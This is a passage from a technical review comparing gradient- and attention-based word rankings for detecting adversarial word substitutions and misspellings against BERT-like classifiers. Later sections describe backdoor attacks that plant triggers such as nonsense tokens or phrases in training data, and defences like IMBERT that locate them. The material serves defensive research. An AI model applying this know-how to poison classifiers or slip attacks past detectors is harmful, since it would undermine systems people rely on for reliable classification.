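The gradient version of GPS was more accurate than the other three in all 12 combinations with word substitutions. It beat attention by about ten percentage points on average and Grad-SAM by about four. Grad-SAM might do better if negative gradients were removed, a step missing from Tuck and Verma's printed formula.

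Attention barely beat random selection, by an average of 1.5 points for BERT-Attack and 1.1 for TextFooler. It did better in ten of the 12 combinations, equally well in one and slightly worse in one, which suggests that it does help a little. Most of the individual differences could be noise, though, because an accuracy near 0.75 measured on 1,000 test texts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

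Tuck and Verma's main result, over 85% accuracy, holds for the gradient version on average but not for every attack. Against BERT-Attack, its accuracy was below 85% in five of the six combinations and only 75.5% on IMDB with DeBERTa. The sharpness detector did better against BERT-Attack on average, even though it doesn't rank words.

BERT-Attack was harder to detect than TextFooler for every version of GPS, including the one that selects words at random. This may be because BERT-Attack changes fewer words. In Li and colleagues' Yelp experiment, it changed about a third as many as TextFooler. But Tuck and Verma used the whole-word version of BERT-Attack, so the difference in the number of words changed may be smaller in their texts.

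These accuracies are only indirect evidence of how well each ranking finds altered words. GPS reached 71% and 78% accuracy with randomly selected words because masking almost any word has more effect in an attacked text than in an original. The average sensitivity of randomly selected words was 0.026 in attacked texts and 0.013 in originals. For words selected by gradient, it was 0.028 and 0.014. A detector can therefore detect some attacks even when few of the selected words were altered.

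The gradient version may also have an advantage unrelated to its ranking. With two classes, all the gradient scores in a text are higher when the classifier's confidence is low, and confidence is often low after attacks that stop as soon as the predicted label changes. GPS normalizes the importance scores using values from the whole training set, which preserves differences in scale between texts, so the BiLSTM can detect the classifier's confidence from the gradient scores.

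The classifier's confidence alone can be a strong signal of an attack. In *GradMask*, Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) tested a detector that uses only the probability of the predicted class. On IMDB reviews with RoBERTa, it gave an attacked text a more suspicious score than an original 92% of the time under PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. Part of the gradient version's lead in accuracy could therefore come from confidence rather than from finding the right words. NDCG avoids this problem because it depends only on how the words within a text are ranked, and it also favours gradients over attention.

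Attention may still be useful when combined with other information. *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) uses attention, word frequency and the victim classifier's responses to identify suspect words, then replaces them. Across four datasets and seven attacks, this raised the classifiers' median accuracy on attacked texts from zero to 93%. As with TextShield's corrector, a restored label does not prove that the method replaced the altered words, and the combined result does not show how much attention contributed.

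### Earlier evidence from GradMask

Four years before GPS, Moon and colleagues had already used the gradient norm to find altered words. GradMask, their detector, ranks tokens by the same norm as the gradient version of GPS and masks the highest-ranked ones, between one and three in the main experiments, all at once. If $m$ is the masked text, its score is the squared change in the probability of the predicted class:

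$$w = \big(p_{\hat{y}}(X') - p_{\hat{y}}(m)\big)^2$$

GradMask flags the text as attacked if $w$ is above a fixed threshold. Unlike GPS, it needs no trained detector, and it measures the change in the prediction rather than in the text's average vector.

In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, an attacker changed "compelling" to "compel" in a film review. GradMask masked "compel", but it also masked "documentary", which the attacker had not changed.

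They also measured how many altered tokens appeared among the five highest-ranked:

| Victim classifier | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72.0% | 48.9% |
| DistilBERT | 48.2% | 31.8% |

If these rates are recall@5, they are far above chance. Moon and colleagues cut IMDB reviews to 200 tokens, so five tokens picked at random from a 200-token review would contain 2.5% of the altered tokens on average. For an AG News item of 43 tokens, the average would be about 12%.

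It is unclear whether the rates are recall, because Moon and colleagues define them only loosely, as the number of altered tokens found among the top five. For a review with $n$ altered words, recall@5 cannot exceed $5/n$. That is 38% for 13 altered words, the average in Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attacks on IMDB. A recall of 72% would therefore require many reviews with few altered tokens. That is possible, since the attacks in the study differ in how many words they change, but Moon and colleagues do not report separate rates for each attack.

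Gradients found altered tokens more often on IMDB than on AG News, the reverse of Tuck and Verma's NDCG results. The different measures may explain this. The top 20 words make up almost half of a typical news item, which raises the scores on AG News, whereas using only the top five gives short texts less of an advantage. AG News also has four classes, so an altered word there is less closely tied to the flipped label. Comparing the two datasets would require the same measure and the chance level for each.

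The victim classifier also made a large difference. With the same ranking method, the rate was 24 points higher for RoBERTa than for DistilBERT on IMDB and 17 points higher on AG News. Tuck and Verma found similar patterns for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but their results may not carry over to smaller models. Moon and colleagues found support for gradients but did not compare them with attention or random selection.

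### Attacks that choose words by gradient

Moon and colleagues found that GradMask, which ranks words by gradient, detected A2T attacks less well than TextFooler attacks for every dataset and classifier they tried. A defender might expect the opposite, because A2T, Yoo and Qi's attack, also chooses its words by gradient.

The table averages results over RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT. Each cell gives GradMask's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The brackets show how often the attack succeeded. BAE-R replaces words with suggestions from a BERT model, much as BERT-Attack does.

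| Attack | Ranks words by | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Gradient | 92.7% (58%) | 79.2% (12%) | 75.3% (25%) |
| BAE-R | Deletion | 93.3% (64%) | 79.2% (14%) | 79.2% (60%) |
| TextFooler | Deletion | 95.4% (91%) | 95.9% (87%) | 82.9% (96%) |

A2T's use of gradients is probably not the main reason it is hard to detect. BAE-R ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, yet it was as hard to detect as A2T on AG News and nearly as hard on IMDB.

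A2T's strict limits are a more likely explanation. It can replace at most 10% of the words, each substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word, and the altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.7 and has no fixed limit on the share of words it changes. A2T therefore makes smaller changes and fails more often.

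Moon and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks choose and craft crucial tokens more carefully, so masking those tokens undoes more of the attack. Stronger attacks could also be easier to detect because of which texts they succeed on. On AG News, A2T fooled the classifiers only 12% of the time, presumably on texts they were already unsure about. GradMask then had to distinguish these attacked texts from their originals. If the classifier was unsure about an original too, masking a few of its tokens could also change the prediction a lot, making the original look attacked. On IMDB, where A2T succeeded more than half the time, GradMask's AUROC was less than three points lower for A2T than for TextFooler, compared with almost 17 points lower on AG News.

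Yoo and Qi's version of TextFooler with gradient ranking could distinguish between these explanations, because it changes only the order in which the attacker tries the words. But an attacker who targets high-gradient words will not always produce a text with high-gradient words in those positions, since a substitute may have a much smaller gradient than the word it replaced.

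## How the rankings compare on character edits

A synonym is an ordinary word that often has a single embedding in the classifier, whereas the tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word into fragments. How the defender combines the fragments' scores can determine whether the misspelled word ranks first or last.

### How a tokenizer treats a misspelling

BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "##sf" and "##on", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have their own tokenizers, which may split the word in different places.

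The network now receives three embeddings for letter strings that seldom occur in this order, instead of the one it learned for the city's name. It has to infer the word from these and the surrounding text. If it fails, the word may stop providing evidence, or the fragments may provide evidence for the wrong class.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked sentiment classifiers by trying every swap, deletion, insertion and neighbouring-key substitution inside the longer words of short film reviews. A single edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. In one example, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" changed the predicted sentiment from positive to negative.

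Pruthi and colleagues found subword models more vulnerable to character edits than word-level models, although they had expected the opposite because subword fragments preserve part of the word. A word-level model maps nearly every misspelling to the same "unknown" vector, which gives the attacker little to choose from, whereas a subword model receives a different input for each edit, so the attacker can choose the most damaging one.

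### Adding or averaging the pieces

Suppose a news item contains "shares", "fell" and "bosfon", and the gradient norms of their tokens are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Norms of its tokens | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fell | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| shares | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| bosfon | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The misspelled word "Bosfon" ranks first when its token scores are summed and last when they are averaged. Tuck and Verma sum the token scores for all their measures, so that complex words count in proportion to their parts. Liu and colleagues, who use gradients to choose which words to misspell, average the tokens' gradient norms, as Yoo and Qi do. Moon and colleagues rank tokens individually, so each fragment of a word gets its own rank.

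Adding up can push a misspelled word to the top even when the underlying measure contains no information about the attack. Every row of the rollout matrix $R$ sums to one, so for a text of $n$ tokens all its entries together sum to $n$. Tuck and Verma's token scores, which add up the rows, therefore average exactly 1. If attention were so even that every token scored 1, the score of word $k$ would be the number of its tokens:

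$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j \in S_k} a_j = |S_k|$$

"Bosfon" would score 3 and outrank every word the tokenizer left whole. Gradient norms cannot be negative either, so each extra piece adds to the word's score. The exception is Grad-SAM as Tuck and Verma print it, which keeps negative values. Three pieces scoring 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3 add up to 0.1, which is less than the first piece alone.

Unaltered words get the same boost when they split into many pieces. A surname or company name may split into as many pieces as a misspelling, and news items are full of names. Averaging removes this bias but also discards a useful clue, because an unusual number of pieces is itself a sign of a misspelling. Ranking words by their number of tokens alone, without gradients or attention, would be a simple way to measure how well this clue locates misspellings. Tuck and Verma's only control was random selection, so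 it is unclear how much of their results on misspelled words comes from influence and how much from the number of pieces.

### GPS on DeepWordBug

The table gives the accuracy with which each version of GPS told DeepWordBug texts from originals.

| Dataset and classifier | Random | Attention | Grad-SAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, RoBERTa | 0.781 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.895 |
| AG News, DeBERTa | 0.782 | 0.902 | 0.860 | 0.897 |
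| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| IMDB, DeBERTa | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.927 |
| Yelp, DeBERTa | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.856 | 0.931 |
| Mean | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

The gradient version is the most accurate on average, as it was for word substitutions. It beats attention in five of the six pairs and trails by half a point in the sixth, which is less than the standard error of about one point.

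Against DeepWordBug on IMDB, the detector is about as accurate when it masks randomly selected words (0.936 and 0.929) as when it uses attention to choose them (0.935 and 0.930). Tuck and Verma write that attention remains competitive here, but these accuracies are little evidence of how well it ranks words.

Attention beats random selection by an average of two points, but almost all of that lead comes from one pair, AG News with DeBERTa, where the gap is 12 points. Over the other five pairs, the lead averages less than a tenth of a point. The 12-point gap is too large to be sampling noise on 1,000 test texts, but nothing similar appears for DeBERTa on Yelp or for TextFooler attacks on the same news items. The cause could be an unusual training run of the detector or a real interaction between DeBERTa's tokenizer and short news texts. Training the detector several times would help distinguish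 between these explanations.

Misspellings seem easier for GPS to detect than synonyms. The gradient version's accuracy averages 0.929 for DeepWordBug and 0.894 for TextFooler. Most of that difference comes from IMDB, where accuracy rises from 0.889 for TextFooler to 0.963 for DeepWordBug, compared with a rise from 0.897 to 0.913 on AG News and Yelp together. The gap between datasets is larger when words are selected at random, with accuracy rising from 0.789 to 0.933 on IMDB and from 0.780 to 0.784 on the other two datasets.

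Attacked IMDB reviews are evidently detectable whichever words the detector masks, and the number of misspellings may be the reason. TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug never edits the same word twice and allows a total edit distance of up to 30, so it can misspell many words in a long review. Tuck and Verma call DeepWordBug the weakest of their three attacks, which would fit with its needing many edits to flip a label. The attacks seem easier to detect from the text's average vector than from the loss, because TextShield and the sharpness detector reached only 0.79 and 0.82 on these reviews, well below random masking.

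Results are similar when detectors are trained on one attack and tested on another. Using Yelp and IMDB texts, Tuck and Verma trained the gradient version on TextFooler and got an F1 score of 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.915 on DeepWordBug. When they trained it on DeepWordBug, it scored 0.943 on DeepWordBug, 0.875 on TextFooler and only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. Labelling every text as attacked would score 0.667 if half the test texts were attacked.

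Tuck and Verma attribute the poor transfer to DeepWordBug's weakness, arguing that a detector trained on a weak attack will struggle with a stronger one. The detector may instead have learned to rely on a clue specific to misspelled texts, such as the inflated scores of words split into many pieces. BERT-Attack inserts words that a language model considers likely in context, so its texts would mostly lack that clue.

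### How well the rankings find misspelled words

Detection accuracy is a particularly poor guide to localisation for character edits, because it does not correlate with NDCG at all for DeepWordBug. Localisation has to be judged from the NDCG curves instead.

Tuck and Verma report that the gradient norm ranks altered words best for all three attacks, including DeepWordBug, which edits characters. But attention comes closer to gradients on character edits than on synonyms. They describe attention rollout as competitive here, and say in the longer results that it sometimes approaches the gradient-based measures, especially in shorter texts.

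Two effects could produce this result even if attention is not sensitive to the misspellings themselves. In short texts, the top 20 words make up so much of the text that every ranking looks good and the differences between rankings shrink. Summing token scores also raises misspelled words in the attention ranking, because they are split into several tokens. It raises synonyms less often, because many of them are single tokens. Summing cannot have helped detection much, since attention did no better than random selection in most pairs. It could still have improved the ranking, because a misspelled word can stand out within its own text without distinguishing that text from originals that contain long names, which are also split into several tokens.

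Recomputing the NDCG curves with averaged scores would show how much of attention's improvement depends on the number of pieces. If the gradient norm kept its lead after averaging, that would be much stronger evidence that misspelled words are influential.

### GradMask on misspelled words

GradMask masks the tokens with the largest gradient norms and measures the change in confidence. It seems to detect misspellings less well than synonyms. Moon and colleagues tested it on 400 pairs of original and misspelled AG News items per classifier. The table compares the AUROC on these pairs with their results for word substitutions on the same dataset.

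| Attack | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| BAE-R | 83.8% | 78.5% |
| A2T | 83.5% | 78.4% |
| Misspellings | 85.6% | 75.8% |

GradMask scores 11 points lower on the misspellings than on TextFooler's substitutions for RoBERTa, and almost 20 points lower for DistilBERT. But the misspellings are about as hard to detect as the substitutions made by A2T and BAE-R, which replace whole words, so the difference between editing letters and replacing words cannot alone explain the results.

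The number of changes may matter more. Moon and colleagues used the attack from Pruthi and colleagues, and TextAttack's implementation alters at most one word per text by default. It also keeps the first and last letters of a word and skips words of fewer than four letters. If Moon and colleagues kept the default, the attack could succeed only where a single typo changed the classifier's prediction, presumably on news items that the classifier was already unsure about. The original texts would then look suspicious too, as they probably do for A2T.

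On AG News with RoBERTa, a detector that uses only the probability of the predicted class has an AUROC of 94.4% for PWWS, the WordNet-based attack, but 65.8% for misspellings. So original and attacked texts differ much less in confidence when the attack is a typo. Masking high-gradient tokens, as GradMask does, added information, improving on that baseline by 20 points for RoBERTa but only five for DistilBERT.

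### Is the drop specific to gradients?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested GradMask on DeepWordBug alongside detectors that do not use gradients. One of these, WDR (word-level differential reaction), from Mosca and colleagues (2022), measures how the victim classifier's logits change when each word is removed, much like an attacker's deletion test, and passes these changes to a separate trained classifier. Another, Zhang and colleagues' own MLMD, masks each word in turn, fills the gap with a language model's top three predictions, and counts how often the victim classifier's label changes.

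The table gives F1 scores for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset and attack | GradMask | WDR | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.940 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| IMDB, DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.936 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.879 |
| SST-2, DeepWordBug | 0.776 | 0.737 | 0.839 |

GradMask, WDR and MLMD all do worse on misspellings, with average drops of 3.5, 4.5 and 3.1 points across the study's three datasets and four victim classifiers. The drop is therefore no more due to gradients than to deletion. Zhang and colleagues also list TextBugger as a character-level attack, but its standard version can swap whole words as well, so DeepWordBug is a cleaner test of character edits.

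GradMLMD reduces the computation MLMD needs by ranking words by gradient norm and processing only the top 30%. Against DeepWordBug on BERT, it scores 0.939 on AG News and 0.935 on IMDB, each only 0.001 below MLMD. Most of the words that matter for detecting a misspelled text therefore seem to have large gradients.

In a more direct check, Zhang and colleagues also report that, on average, MLMD could have skipped 86% of the words that the gradient ranking discards without harm. But discarding words at random would achieve at least 70%, because at least 70% of all words were skippable. Also, a word that MLMD needs is not always one that the attacker altered.

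### Why GPS and GradMask disagree

Comparing accuracies from the two studies helps show where they disagree, although the victim classifiers differ. Zhang and colleagues tested GradMask on BERT, and the GPS results below are for RoBERTa.

| Detector | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, DeepWordBug | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradMask | 0.962 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.870 |
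| GPS, gradient version | 0.887 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.958 |

GradMask and GPS find misspellings equally well on AG News. GradMask seems weak on misspellings there only because it finds TextFooler's synonyms much better than GPS does. On IMDB, GPS is better at finding misspellings, but it also succeeds on that dataset when the words are selected at random.

The two detectors also measure different things after masking. If a synonym adds evidence for the wrong class, masking it removes that evidence and confidence falls, which is the change GradMask detects. A misspelling may instead have flipped the label by removing evidence for the right class. Masking the misspelled word doesn't restore that evidence, so confidence may hardly change.

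If this account is right, filling the gap with a real word should help more against misspellings than against synonyms. Zhang and colleagues compared GradMLMD with a version that masks words but does not refill them, on two datasets, using BERT and a CNN, an older kind of network that scans short stretches of text. Refilling raised the F1 score by an average of 5.2 points for DeepWordBug and 2.3 for TextFooler, and the gain was larger for DeepWordBug in all four combinations of dataset and model. Part of the difference may only reflect DeepWordBug's lower starting scores.

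GPS masks whole words and measures how far the average of the token vectors moves, whether or not the prediction changes. Masking "bosfon", which is split into "bo", "##sf" and "##on", replaces three token vectors with one, while masking "fell" replaces one with one. A word split into several tokens can therefore move the average further, whatever its meaning. GradMask masks single tokens, so it may hide "##sf" but leave "bo" and "##on" in place.

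GPS has another advantage because its BiLSTM is trained on DeepWordBug examples and can learn what distinguishes them, while GradMask applies a threshold to one number. These examples are not essential, though, since GPS also did well on DeepWordBug after training only on TextFooler.

### Spell-checking

A spell-checker can locate character-level attacks by flagging misspelled words, without access to the victim classifier. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are relatively easy to stop this way, and *RTD-Guard* (2026), a detector for word substitutions, leaves them out of its tests for that reason. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) also relies on text preprocessing, and tests its classifier on three attacks: DeepWordBug, Pruthi and colleagues' attack, and a version of TextBugger limited to character edits.

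Pruthi and colleagues built a word recognizer for this purpose. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and a BiLSTM uses these to predict the intended word in context. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect if the word is in the recognizer's vocabulary. For words outside its vocabulary, it can fall back on a second recognizer trained on more text.

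"Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition" tested a word recognizer on film reviews in which every word of four or more letters, apart from stop words, was misspelled. The recognizer got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.2% for After the Deadline, the best free spell-checker the researchers found. Placed in front of BERT, the recognizer raised accuracy under one-edit attacks from 45.8% to 75%. It worked best against swaps, with 88.3% accuracy, and less well against deletions (81.1%) and insertions (78.0%).

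The remaining gap is partly because the attacker can search for edits that the recognizer gets wrong. Pruthi and colleagues found that lowering the recognizer's error rate did not always make the classifier more robust. Robustness also improved when the recognizer produced few distinct outputs for the possible misspellings of a sentence, since that left the attacker fewer options.

A spell-checker used to locate adversarial edits misses those that produce another word, such as "trail" for "trial". It also flags ordinary typos, slang and unfamiliar names, which are common in online reviews, and does not show which of them affected the prediction. An importance ranking could help by ordering the flagged words. None of these studies tested that combination, although it seems a more natural use of gradients against misspellings than searching the whole text.

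### Edits that are not typing errors

Spell-checkers do much worse on edits that don't resemble typing errors. Liu and colleagues' attack favours replacements that look like the original, such as "11" for "ll" in "dallas". In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) found that both a standard spell-checker and Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer performed poorly on a benchmark with visually similar characters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces between words. Their method combines string similarity with BERT's predictions of which word fits the context. It needs no training and restored the text about as well as crowd workers who had seen three examples.

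Edits can be even subtler in other scripts, such as Arabic. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five sentiment classifiers in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* by inserting diacritics (small marks that indicate vowels), replacing letters with similar-looking ones, or changing spellings to match another dialect. The table gives accuracy before and after each attack.

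| Classifier | Before | Diacritics | Similar letters | Dialect spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |

The results depend heavily on the classifier. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT handled similar-looking letters best because its training data included many dialects and noisy tweets in mixed scripts. Training on attacked texts raised AraBERT's accuracy from 2% to 22.6% for diacritics and from 0% to 20.9% for similar letters, but it still misclassified most of the attacked texts.

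According to the paper, grammar checkers have difficulty detecting inserted diacritics, which are a legitimate part of written Arabic. But the tweets in its dataset originally contained none, so a defender could find every altered word in that dataset by searching for diacritics, and undo the attack by deleting them. This would not work on texts that normally include diacritics, or against attacks that substitute similar-looking letters.

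Alajmi and colleagues did not test whether gradients or attention could locate the edits. There is less reason to expect either method to succeed here than on DeepWordBug's edits, because these three attacks choose characters without first ranking words by importance. Many of the altered words may therefore have little influence on the prediction, and even a perfect measure of influence would rank those words low.

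## Evidence from planted words whose positions are known

An attacker's edits show which words changed, but not how much each one contributed to the flipped label. If a ranking puts an unchanged word first, the ranking may be wrong, or that word may have had the most influence. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by planting a word in the training data and making it determine the label, so that they know both where the word is and that the classifier relies on it.

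### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", occur nowhere in the original texts. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the class only if another special token is also present.
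- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the class.

Each planted example was a copy of a real text with the tokens inserted at random positions and the label replaced by the one the shortcut required. These examples made each dataset 20% larger.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers relied on the shortcut. On test texts that all contained it, BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the other words did not help predict these labels.

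The second check matters because a classifier may ignore a planted feature if it has another way to get the answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A classifier trained on those pictures was accurate when shown either only the background or only the animal. An explanation that highlighted the animal would therefore not have been wrong.

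### How much the gradient variant matters

Bastings and colleagues took the top-ranked tokens, as many as the shortcut contained, and calculated the share that were planted. The table gives the mean and the lowest result across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Integrated gradients appear with two baselines, the zero vector and a mask or "unknown" token.

| Measure | BERT, mean | BERT, lowest | LSTM, mean | LSTM, lowest |
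|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or "unknown" baseline | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, the gradient norm locates the planted tokens almost perfectly, and the L1 norm does equally well. Averaging the components of the same gradient vectors finds fewer than half of the tokens.

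With a single planted token in IMDB reviews, gradient times input ranked that token first in 59% of texts, but its average rank was 106. In the other 41%, it must have ranked about 257th on average, near the bottom of a typical review. The mean of the components shows the same pattern. Both measures apparently gave the planted token a large score in nearly every text, but often with the wrong sign. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores might have fixed this.

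This weakens the case for using signs to rule out words that oppose the flipped label. In these BERT classifiers, doing so would often have ruled out the one word that decided the prediction.

Taking gradients of the probability instead of the logit made little difference for gradient norm or gradient times input. These classifiers have a single logit, so the switch multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor. It did affect integrated gradients, because the factor varies along the integration path. With the mask baseline, BERT's mean precision fell from 0.66 to 0.46.

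The best measure for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Gao and colleagues used an LSTM when they concluded that gradients are a bad measure of importance, so their conclusion may not apply to transformers.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the comparison left out attention. But it did include a case that resembles an attack, in which the planted tokens always contradicted the text's original label, and the results were very similar.

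### Gradients and attention on backdoor triggers

Attackers also plant shortcuts. In a backdoor attack, they insert a trigger, such as the letters "cf", into some of the training texts and give those texts the label they want. The trained classifier behaves normally unless a text contains the trigger.

*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for triggers using the victim classifier's gradients or attention. The gradient version ranks tokens by the same gradient norm that GradMask and GPS use. The attention version ranks each token by the attention it receives from all tokens in the last layer, averaged over heads. Both versions then delete or mask the top $K$ tokens.

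The attacked model was a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, AG News or OLID, a collection of offensive and inoffensive posts. One attack inserted one, three or five nonsense tokens into each text as the trigger, and another inserted a whole sentence, such as "I watched this movie". The table gives the share of the top $K$ tokens that belonged to the trigger, where $K$ is the trigger's length.

| Trigger | Ranking | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
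|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense tokens | Gradient | 98.5% | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Nonsense tokens | Attention | 56.7% | 60.6% | 35.5% |
| Sentence | Gradient | 73.1% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| Sentence | Attention | 59.9% | 68.7% | 65.2% |

Gradients are far better than attention at finding nonsense tokens. The gap is smaller for trigger sentences, and attention does better on OLID, but trigger sentences are also a less reliable test. A classifier can recognize a trigger sentence from one or two of its words, so a ranking that leaves out the others may accurately reflect their influence.

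A real defender doesn't know how many trigger tokens to look for. Deleting the top $K = 3$ tokens ranked by gradient from every SST-2 text cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 36.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 16.6 percentage points, because decisive words such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film" rank highly too. Ranking by attention instead lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, but 70.7% of attacks still succeeded.

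To limit the loss of accuracy, He and colleagues deleted a token only if its gradient norm was *below* 1. This works because a trigger makes the classifier extremely confident, so the factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$ shrinks every gradient in the text. The loss of accuracy fell to one point, but 60.4% of attacks still succeeded. If the exact number of triggers in each text had been known, the success rate would have been 12.2%. The same rule would work poorly against adversarial substitutions, because they often leave the classifier unsure and the gradients large.

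The gradient version also failed against a backdoor triggered by an unusual sentence structure, so there was no inserted word for a ranking to find. The attack still succeeded 94.1% of the time on SST-2.

Attention may have done worse partly because it was averaged over heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention shifts strongly to the trigger in certain heads of a backdoored model. Averaging these heads with the rest would weaken the signal. Scores from an attribution method based on integrated gradients also shift to the trigger in these heads, and far fewer connections between tokens get a high score than with attention.

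Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combined the two kinds of score. Let $a_k$ be the attention that token $k$ receives from all tokens, averaged over every head and layer, and let $z$ be the logit of the predicted class. The token's score is

$$\text{score}_k = (a_k - \bar{a}) \cdot \frac{\left\|\nabla_{e_k} z\right\|_2}{\bar{g}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{g}$ are the average attention and the average gradient norm in the text. A token with below-average attention gets a negative score however large its gradient is, so attention acts as a filter on the gradient ranking. If the highest score in a text is unusually large compared with ordinary texts, the defence changes one or two characters of the suspicious tokens and classifies the text again.

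On AG News, fewer attacks succeeded with the combined score than with attention or gradients alone, for both backdoor methods and all three classifiers tested. But the attack success rate depends on flagging the right texts as well as finding the trigger within them. Gradients alone found 94% of nonsense triggers on AG News in He and colleagues' experiment, so much of the improvement may come from better flagging.

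The combined defence did less well on the classifiers that Tuck and Verma used for GPS. It reduced the attack success rate to zero in all nine tests on BERT, but on AG News one attack still succeeded 27% of the time against RoBERTa and another 49% of the time against DeBERTa.

### Planted words that look ordinary

Nonsense tokens are easy to find partly because they have no other use. Zhou and colleagues instead planted two of the most common words in English. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles.

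The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. The BiLSTM's vectors at other positions may carry some information about nearby articles, but a defender relying on the attention weights would still have looked in the wrong places.

In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. These articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points across training runs. Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can therefore produce very different attention rankings. Zhou and colleagues did not test gradients on these reviews, so the experiment does not show whether gradients would have done better.

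More common words are not always harder to find. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AttDef, a defence that scores tokens by relevance propagation and collects suspected triggers from the whole training set. Averaged over four datasets, it recovered 81% of rare triggers, 39% of moderately common ones and 76% of very common ones. Fewer than a quarter of the words it flagged were real triggers.

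Das and colleagues tested a backdoor that replaces words with learned substitutes, which is closer to a semantic substitution attack than inserting nonsense. Their defence reduced its success rate to zero on BERT and to between 2% and 20% on DeBERTa. They also planted whole phrases, such as "a crimson echo" and "james bond", and one word in each received most of the score ("crimson" and "bond" in these examples). Corrupting the highest-scoring tokens left at most 6% of these attacks successful, so the classifier had apparently learned to rely mainly on that word. A defender who wanted to find every planted word would have missed the others, even though the ranking was correct about influence.

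### From planted words to substitutions

In the planted tests, as in the GPS results, gradients usually beat attention, and on BERT-like models the plain gradient norm beats integrated gradients. But the planted tests are much easier, because a trigger is designed to outweigh everything else in the text, whereas an adversarial substitute is usually one of several words that together push the text just across a decision boundary.

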